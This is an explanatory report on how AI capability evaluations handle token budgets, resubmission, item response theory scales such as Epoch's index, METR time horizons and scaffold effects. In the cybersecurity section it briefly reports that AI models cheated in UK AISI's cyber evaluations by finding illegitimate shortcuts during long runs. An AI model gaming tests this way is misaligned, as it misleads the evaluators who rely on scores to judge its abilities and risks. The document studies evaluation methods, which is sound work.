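| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
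| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 86 | 0.9M to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5M to 16M | 30M | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (difficult medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 |

The usual token limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are estimates, because their leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where those limits would have applied, then used the upper end of that range as the baseline for measuring the gain.

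This choice matters a lot for TerminalBench. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is an increase of only about a third, so the score couldn't have risen much even on a steep curve. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gains are about 12 points for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 article about this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. That is compatible with the tiny gains in the table because the table starts from a higher budget.

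The FrontierMath average is based on 12 tasks worth 8.3 points each, so the whole gain equals each model solving between one and two more tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen these public problems in training. They report a margin of ±11.0 points around the FrontierMath average, almost as large as the gain itself, and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. These wide margins suggest that the benefit of a larger budget differed a great deal between models.

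On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores plateaued within 16,000 tokens. The study's results don't establish whether medical conversations inherently benefit little from longer work or whether this scaffold and grading method failed to produce or detect a gain.

### Repeated submissions and feedback

A run with a large budget also has time for more answers. McFadyen and colleagues separated out this effect by comparing the share of runs in which the first submission was correct with the share in which any submission was:

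| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 |

Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on the first two. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. This suggests that feedback helps so much there by giving a model with a wrong answer a reason to try another. Scores on that benchmark kept rising for a dozen or so submissions, whereas on FrontierMath and HealthBench, models made 90% of their gain within three.

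Outside TerminalBench, more than 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model repeated its answers, with part of the token budget unused. Scores on these benchmarks level off because the models stop producing new ideas, so raising the limit from 10 to 100 million tokens would change the scores little unless something else in the scaffold kept the models working.

HealthBench scores rise by 13 to 16 points with resubmission and barely change with a larger token budget. These results are consistent if three short answers use fewer than 16,000 tokens in total. The resubmission figures also use a different scoring rule, which counts a conversation as solved if its score is above the median of 0.38.

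One objection to this protocol is that someone who asks a model for a diagnosis wants one answer, and nobody is there to tell the model whether it's right. If a model submits 17, then 42, then 17 again, and the correct answer is 42, the attempt is counted as a success even though the user would have been left with 17. Oracle feedback helps the model further by letting it eliminate wrong answers one by one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could otherwise have guessed its way through the options.

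In reply, they rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. This must refer to scoring by the last submission, because resubmission added 12.7 points over the first. The findings on larger budgets, and on one long run versus several short ones, were the same under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

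The objection therefore applies more to the level of the scores than to the shape of the curves. On FrontierMath, a larger budget adds 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it adds 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it, so about half of the larger gain depends on someone who already knows the answers. Oracle feedback is more realistic for programming and formal proofs, where a user can run tests or a proof checker, though the user's tests may be weaker than the benchmark's.

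### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can allow one run of 10 million or ten independent runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing the same runs, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
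| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |

On the first two benchmarks, models answer questions without tools, so starting over loses little progress. On the other three, each run must first build up a working state, for instance by reading source code, and a short run may end before it makes useful progress. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues analyzed two agent benchmarks task by task and found that the logarithm of the tokens a model needs for a given task varies little between successful runs. If a task reliably takes about 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will probably all fail.

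The comparison probably favours the short runs on question-answering benchmarks, because it equalises the token limits but not the tokens actually used. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run usually stopped early because it repeated answers, and left much of its token budget unused, while ten runs could use ten times as many tokens before they stopped.

Grading errors can also inflate a score when a model gets credit for the best of several attempts, because this favors attempts that were scored too high. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked it against two stronger models, its scores were more than 0.2 too high on 17% of submissions and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. They argue that such errors cancel out, but this happens only when scores are averaged. On Humanity's Last Exam this isn't a concern, because GPT-4o-mini marked only 1 of 2,186 wrong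 answers correct.

On every benchmark, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that on open-ended tasks, where solutions can always improve, agents in long runs make strong gains early on but eventually fall below what independent sampling achieves. It rates solution quality with Elo scores, the system used in chess.

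### Cybersecurity tasks

UK AISI's cyber evaluations are the clearest case of scores that keep rising as the token budget grows. In one set of 71 self-contained exercises, ten models had a limit of 50 million tokens, oracle feedback and a scaffold similar to the one in the main study. All ten were still improving at the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI report with the security company Irregular, found that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

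At that limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running each of the 71 tasks five times would therefore cost roughly $3,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but some leaderboard publishers can't.

A longer exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its score is the average share of steps completed. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, so a flat curve can mean either that a model is stuck or that it has nearly finished the exercise.

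Tight token limits affect long tasks most. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that growth in token use over time may only reflect models doing larger tasks, rather than using more tokens on the same tasks.

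A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. UK AISI measures time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

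According to the same article, the institute knows that the low limit understates the models' capabilities, but still uses it for its published trend because a fixed low limit keeps the test hard enough to measure change. Without the limit, the newest models solve nearly every task, leaving too few failures to estimate a time horizon.

Some successes late in a long run may not reflect the skill that the task was meant to test, because a longer run gives a model more time to find an illegitimate shortcut as well as a real solution. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

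The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds less persistent growth, with performance reaching a plateau past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. The choice of benchmarks might explain the disagreement, since even the benchmarks within McFadyen and colleagues' study differ considerably from one another.

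### What improves between model generations

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessor never solved, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure each of these separately:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
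- *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

If an older model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, and succeeds on each of those in 60% of its runs, it scores 30%. A newer model that can solve 60 of the tasks, and succeeds on each of those in 80% of its runs, scores 48%. Efficiency doesn't affect either score under a generous token limit, but under a tight one, runs that would have succeeded with more tokens count as failures.

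The next table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. The cyber row covers the ten models from UK AISI's exercises.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Cyber exercises | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
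| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The token figures cover different tasks for different models, and newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take longer. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks that every model could solve, the savings remained on the same four benchmarks, although they fell to about 60% on the cyber exercises. Despite these average gains, UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

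McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed token budget may increasingly understate newer models' capabilities. Their evidence is good on the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens. It is weak on the other three benchmarks, where there was little or no relationship between a model's release date and how much it gained from extra tokens.

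### Comparing two models at one budget

If two models' curves have different slopes, the result of a comparison depends on the budget. In this invented example, model A works quickly but has limited reach, and model B is slower but can solve more tasks:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1M | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5M | 36% | 32% |
| 5M | 38% | 38% |
| 50M | 40% | 56% |

At 1 million tokens, A leads B by 10 points. At 5 million the models tie, and at 50 million B leads by 16. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million could still have noticed that the tie wouldn't last, because A gained 2 points between 2.5 million and 5 million tokens while B gained 6. These gains put $g_{\text{cap}}$ at about 7 for A and 20 for B.

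A fixed token budget will probably shrink a real difference between successive model generations more often than reverse it, because newer models tend to start succeeding at lower budgets as well as reaching higher final scores. A small budget can be enough if the aim is only to detect a difference. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, while the full evaluation used five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

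Two systems with the same budget can spend different amounts. On the *Agents' Last Exam* benchmark (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 45.8% for $326, while Claude Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold cost 3.6 times as much and scored 40.5%. A curve of score against budget shows how one system's score changes as its limit rises, so it doesn't imply that the systems that spend the most are the best.

Irregular proposes choosing a limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the five-run example at the start of this section, where each run stops once it succeeds, a limit of 1 million tokens uses 4.8 million tokens per success. This falls to 3.8 million at a limit of 3 million, then rises to 5.6 million at a limit of 10 million, because the run that never succeeds uses all 10 million tokens. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits a company that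 wants finished work at a good price, but it would be a poor choice for assessing risk because it misses the success at 7 million tokens.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown proposes publishing curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same. Published sources often omit even the limits on a run. Of the 61 that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks in their study, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions each run allowed.

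## How are scores on different tests put on one scale?

A curve of score against budget compares models on a single benchmark, but evaluators often want to compare models that have no benchmark in common. These gaps arise because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and few people run old models on new benchmarks. A model that scores 60% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 30% on a hard benchmark. To tell which is stronger, the evaluator needs to know how much harder the second benchmark is. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers from the same table of results.

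### One parameter, then two

The simplest version uses one number for each test-taker and one for each task. It is known as the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician who published it in 1960, or as the one-parameter model:

$$P(i \text{ solves } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of test-taker $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, so the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty. A test-taker succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty, 73% of the time when ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower.

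In the Rasch model, the number of tasks solved is enough to determine a test-taker's ability if everyone attempts the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives this property as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. The property is convenient but also a strong assumption, since it means that ability does not depend on whether an AI model solved the hard tasks or the easy ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares models this way. It chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$,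 or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI controlled the scaffold and token budgets on every benchmark, so it measured these abilities under one kind of assistance. Scores still depend on the prompt. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from the model's developer, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

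The two-parameter model adds a slope $a_j$ for each task:

$$P(i \text{ solves } j) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

With a slope of 2, test-takers one unit below the difficulty succeed 12% of the time, and those one unit above it succeed 88% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, these rates are 38% and 62%, so a pass or fail is much weaker evidence of who is stronger. A slope of zero means weak and strong test-takers do equally well, which can happen if the official answer is wrong.

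With slopes in the model, tasks no longer count equally. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show that the best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected and observed scores match when each question is weighted by its slope. Two models with the same average score can therefore get different ability estimates, depending on which questions they answered well. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate scale to each subject in the MMLU test. Slopes averaged 1.93 in high school government and politics but only 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a slope of zero.

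### Estimating both at once

The evaluator starts with neither the abilities nor the difficulties. A task's failure rate isn't a good substitute for its difficulty, because, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, it matters how capable the models that failed were. If only weak models attempted a task, it will look harder than it is. Takayama and Shimizu get around this by alternating:

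1. Start with rough values based on the observed responses.
2. Keep the tasks' values fixed, and find the ability for each model that best fits its results.
3. Keep the abilities fixed, and find the difficulty and slope for each task that best fit its results.
4. Reset the scale, and repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

Step 4 is necessary because the test results don't determine the scale. The model's predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Other evaluators set the average difficulty to 0.

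The results must also overlap, just as they must when scaffolds differ. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 73% | untested |
| Model B | untested | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 27% |

Model C's log-odds are 0 on X and −1 on Y, so Y is one unit harder. Model A's ability is one unit above X's difficulty. Model B's ability equals Y's difficulty, which is also one unit above X's. A and B therefore have the same ability, even though their scores differ by 23 points. This comparison is possible only because C took both benchmarks.

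When a comparison relies on one link, any problem with that link affects the comparison. Suppose C had a better scaffold on Y than on X, and so scored 50% on Y instead of 27%. Y would then look as easy as X, and B would drop one unit below A even though B's result had not changed.

Takayama and Shimizu found a shift of this kind in real data. They combined MMLU results from two leaderboards with 22 models in common. One leaderboard, HELM, records whether the model's answer was correct, while the other records the probability the model gave to the correct option. A model that puts 60% on the correct option gets 0.6 from the second leaderboard but probably a full mark from HELM. The same models tended to get higher estimated abilities from HELM's data. Scoring each model's most probable option as right or wrong removed much of the difference in average scores, but gaps remained for individual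 models and subjects, in both directions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses these methods to put models from several years on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

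Each whole benchmark counts as a single task, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score on the valid questions counts as 1. For instance, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers turned out to have errors, so the highest achievable score was 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%.

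Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ECI, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The programming benchmark WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 140, the calculation is

$$\mu = \sigma\big(0.08 \times (140 - 145.4)\big) = \sigma(-0.432) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.432}} \approx 0.39$$

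so the model should score about 39%. The visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, and the same model should score only 25% there. At an ECI of 150 the order reverses, with 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

Actual scores vary around these expectations. Epoch describes the variation with a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. If a benchmark's scores are typically 10 points away from the expected score when that score is 50%, they are about 4 points away when it is 95%.

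The fit is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and narrows those ranges with the data. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they favour no value within the range. The priors also don't use release dates or training compute. Slopes and noise levels have looser, shared priors. How much slopes usually vary is estimated from all the benchmarks together, so a benchmark with few scores is unlikely to get an extreme slope. The software then draws thousands of complete sets of values that are compatible with the scores. A model's ECI is its average over these draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

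Two models anchor the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose that in one draw their raw scores are 1.0 and 3.0, and a third model's is 3.5. The third model's lead over GPT-5 is a quarter of the gap between the anchors, so its ECI in this draw is 155. If its raw score is still 3.5 in another draw but the anchors' are 1.2 and 2.8, its ECI is about 159. Because the anchors' ECIs are fixed, Epoch's method moves their uncertainty into the ECIs of all the other models. Only differences between models' ECIs are meaningful. Epoch AI explains that a model's ECI can change slightly when new results for other models arrive.

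Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near the ends of the scale contain little information. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside the range. On WeirdML, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 1 ECI point, whereas a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to almost 7, so two points of noise matter much more near the top.

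### What taking the best score does

Ho and colleagues listed models under particular reasoning settings, such as GPT-5 at high effort. Epoch AI now gives each model a single ECI score. When a model has results at several settings, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It combines results only when the model name and release date match. Its examples of settings are reasoning effort and the company serving the model. It doesn't mention scaffolds, though the wording of the rule would allow for them.

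This brings the ECI closer to measuring the best performance a model can reach with strong elicitation, rather than its average strength. But it covers only the settings that someone tested, and the best setting may differ between benchmarks. If a model got its best mathematics score at maximum effort and its best coding score at medium effort, its ECI would combine scores that no single setting produced.

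Taking the maximum also favors lucky results. Suppose a model would score 60% on average at each of three settings, and chance typically moves a result by 3 points. The best of the three will average about 62.5%, which on a benchmark like WeirdML adds 1.3 ECI points. Models tested at many settings, probably the popular ones, gain the most. Epoch's published interval doesn't correct for this, since the fit uses only the highest score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem by estimating a separate capability for each effort level.

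Differences between scaffolds still affect the index. Epoch AI runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, which Ho and colleagues say generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. The remaining 14 rely on scores reported by developers, which Epoch AI acknowledges may be cherry-picked. The equation has no scaffold term (the next section covers adding one), so when a better scaffold raises a model's score, it also raises the model's estimated capability.

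A single number can't show that a model is good at coding and poor at images, but it still predicts many scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the method accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses the same curve but takes the difficulty of each task from people. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance that model $m$ succeeds on task $j$ is

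$$p_{m,j} = \sigma\big(\beta_m(\log h_m - \log t_j)\big)$$

where $t_j$ is the time that a skilled human needs for the task, $h_m$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta_m$ is its slope. In IRT terms, $\log h_m$ is the ability and $\log t_j$ the difficulty. Because human working times fix the difficulties in advance, METR can fit each model separately and needs no other models to link the tasks. The slope belongs to the model here and not to the task.

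The suite METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no usable timing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, run the model six times on every task in the test set, and check the runs for cheating. In the fit, each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 has four times the influence of a single task rather than 16 times. METR computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping over families, tasks and attempts.

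The slope determines how far the horizon falls when an evaluator requires a higher success rate. The 80% horizon is $h_m(1/4)^{1/\beta_m}$. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour if its slope is 1, or 15 minutes if its slope is 0.5.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, the estimate was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end is an extrapolation. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

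METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models are weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

### How much the curve and the tasks matter

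For a model near the top of the suite, the shape of the curve can greatly affect the estimated horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A steep logistic curve gives almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

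The choice of tasks matters more, according to METR. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7. Horizons differ far more across domains. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more had measured human times. The longest estimates in a noisy set are usually too long, which probably inflates the best models' horizons. When METR tried to correct for this, the horizons fell by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

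A more basic objection is that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for a model. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how difficulty for models changes with human time, instead of assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

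The scaffold can also affect the horizon. When METR moved its tests to new evaluation software, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old set-up, although all the new horizons stayed within the old intervals. These intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, so they are too wide to judge whether a scaffold made a difference on the same tasks.

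### Few models and many tasks

A school exam might have 50 questions and thousands of students. An AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether IRT still works under these conditions. They took realistic task characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of results under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check how well an estimator recovered them. They did this under 18,000 conditions with four estimators:

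- *Marginal maximum likelihood* finds the task values that fit best on average over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws many plausible sets of values, as Epoch's software does.
- *Variational inference* replaces those draws with a simpler approximation that is faster to compute.
- A *neural estimator*, from *Lost in Benchmarks?*, trains a network to estimate abilities and task characteristics together.

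The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Those that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable model rankings and estimates of task characteristics when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a very large benchmark and 30 models may therefore have no estimator that is both feasible and reliable.

A task's difficulty and slope can be hard to estimate when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose half the models are weak, half are strong, and none are in between. If every weak model fails a task and every strong one solves it, the difficulty could be anywhere in the gap, and the slope could be almost any large number. Adding more models to either cluster won't help much. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* selects models across a wide range of capability, which makes such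 gaps less likely.

The most direct way to reduce these errors is to test more distinct models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in a task's difficulty and slope shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. CAISI's overall scale uses 35 models. Even if all 35 had abilities close to a task's difficulty, one attempt each would leave an error of about 0.34 in log-odds, or 59 points on CAISI's scale, in the estimate of that difficulty. Repeated runs of the same model reduce the noise in its results but don't increase the number of distinct models. Errors for individual tasks partly cancel when an ability estimate draws on many tasks, so they matter more when selecting or diagnosing particular tasks.

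Evaluators can also estimate fewer parameters. METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it. Using a single slope for all models gave the best predictions, which suggests that separate slopes mostly added noise. CAISI's one-parameter statistical model is similarly simple, but it ignores real differences between tasks.

Task estimates also improve when the data include models' answer probabilities instead of only right-or-wrong results. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models with right-or-wrong results, adding 50 models with answer probabilities improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding a small number of models with right-or-wrong results to 100 with probabilities made the estimates worse. Some developers don't reveal these probabilities,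 and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to report.

Uncertainty estimates at least show when models are too close to rank. The original neural estimator gave none, and *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds them without retraining it. An evaluator can also run a small simulation like that of Jiang and colleagues. The evaluator simulates a table of scores with the same number of models, the same tasks and the same missing scores as the real one, then checks whether the chosen estimator recovers the ranking used to generate the table.

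Epoch's index has the opposite proportions, with 264 models and only 59 benchmarks. Its flat prior also doesn't assume that abilities follow a bell curve, so the problems that Jiang and colleagues found should affect it less. The newest and hardest benchmarks are the exception, because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty.

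## How is the model's contribution separated from the scaffold's?

The scales in the previous section count a scaffold's help as part of the model's capability. Evaluators can correct for this by estimating an effect for each scaffold as well as for each model. This is easiest when every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks.

### Every model in every scaffold

In this invented grid, two models run in two scaffolds:

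| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Model B | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |
| Mean | 30% | 67.5% | 48.75% |

An evaluator can split these scores into parts:

- The *model effect* is a model's mean minus the overall mean, which is +16.25 points for A and −16.25 for B.
- The *scaffold effect* is a scaffold's mean minus the overall mean, which is −18.75 points for scaffold 1 and +18.75 for scaffold 2.
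- The *interaction* is whatever the two effects leave over. For B in scaffold 2, the overall mean plus both effects comes to 51.25%. The actual score is 55%, so the interaction is +3.75 points.
- *Run-to-run variation* is the distance between a single run of a pairing and that pairing's average. Measuring it takes repeated runs.

In symbols, the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ on run $r$ is

$$y_{msr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{msr}$$

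where $\mu$ is the overall mean and the other terms are the four parts in the order above. To compare their sizes, the evaluator squares each part and adds up the squares over the whole grid. In a complete grid with equal numbers of runs, the four sums add up exactly to the total variation, so each part has a percentage share. In the example, the model's share is 42%, the scaffold's is 56% and the interaction's is 2%.

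Squaring makes small parts look negligible. The interaction's share is only 2%, but scaffold 2 adds 45 points to B's score and only 30 to A's. That difference would matter a lot to someone choosing a scaffold for B.

*MedicalHarness* applies this method to five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. Each pairing ran three times on 107 medical tasks of four kinds. Rounded to whole percentages, the shares were:

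| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Search in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Browser tasks | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Mean of the four | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Some of the interaction share is due to chance, because each pairing's average comes from only three runs and part of the random variation in those averages gets counted as interaction. In a grid of this size, chance alone should produce an interaction share about a third as large as the run-to-run share. That is about 13 of the 14 points for the data workflows, where hardly any run succeeded, but only about 4 of the 14 points for the patient histories. So there is good evidence of an interaction in the patient histories and almost none in the workflows.

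The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. *MedicalHarness* divides the average variance from changing the scaffold by the average variance from changing the model. For the patient histories, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with only the three in the main results. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 7.8 on a set of coding tasks, with three frontier models and three configurations of one scaffold. The more the models in a grid differ in strength, the less important scaffolds will look.

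For the calculations and patient histories, much of the scaffold effect came from whether a run ended with an answer. A model's answer rate differed by up to 54 points across scaffolds. On the questions a model answered in every scaffold, its scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points.

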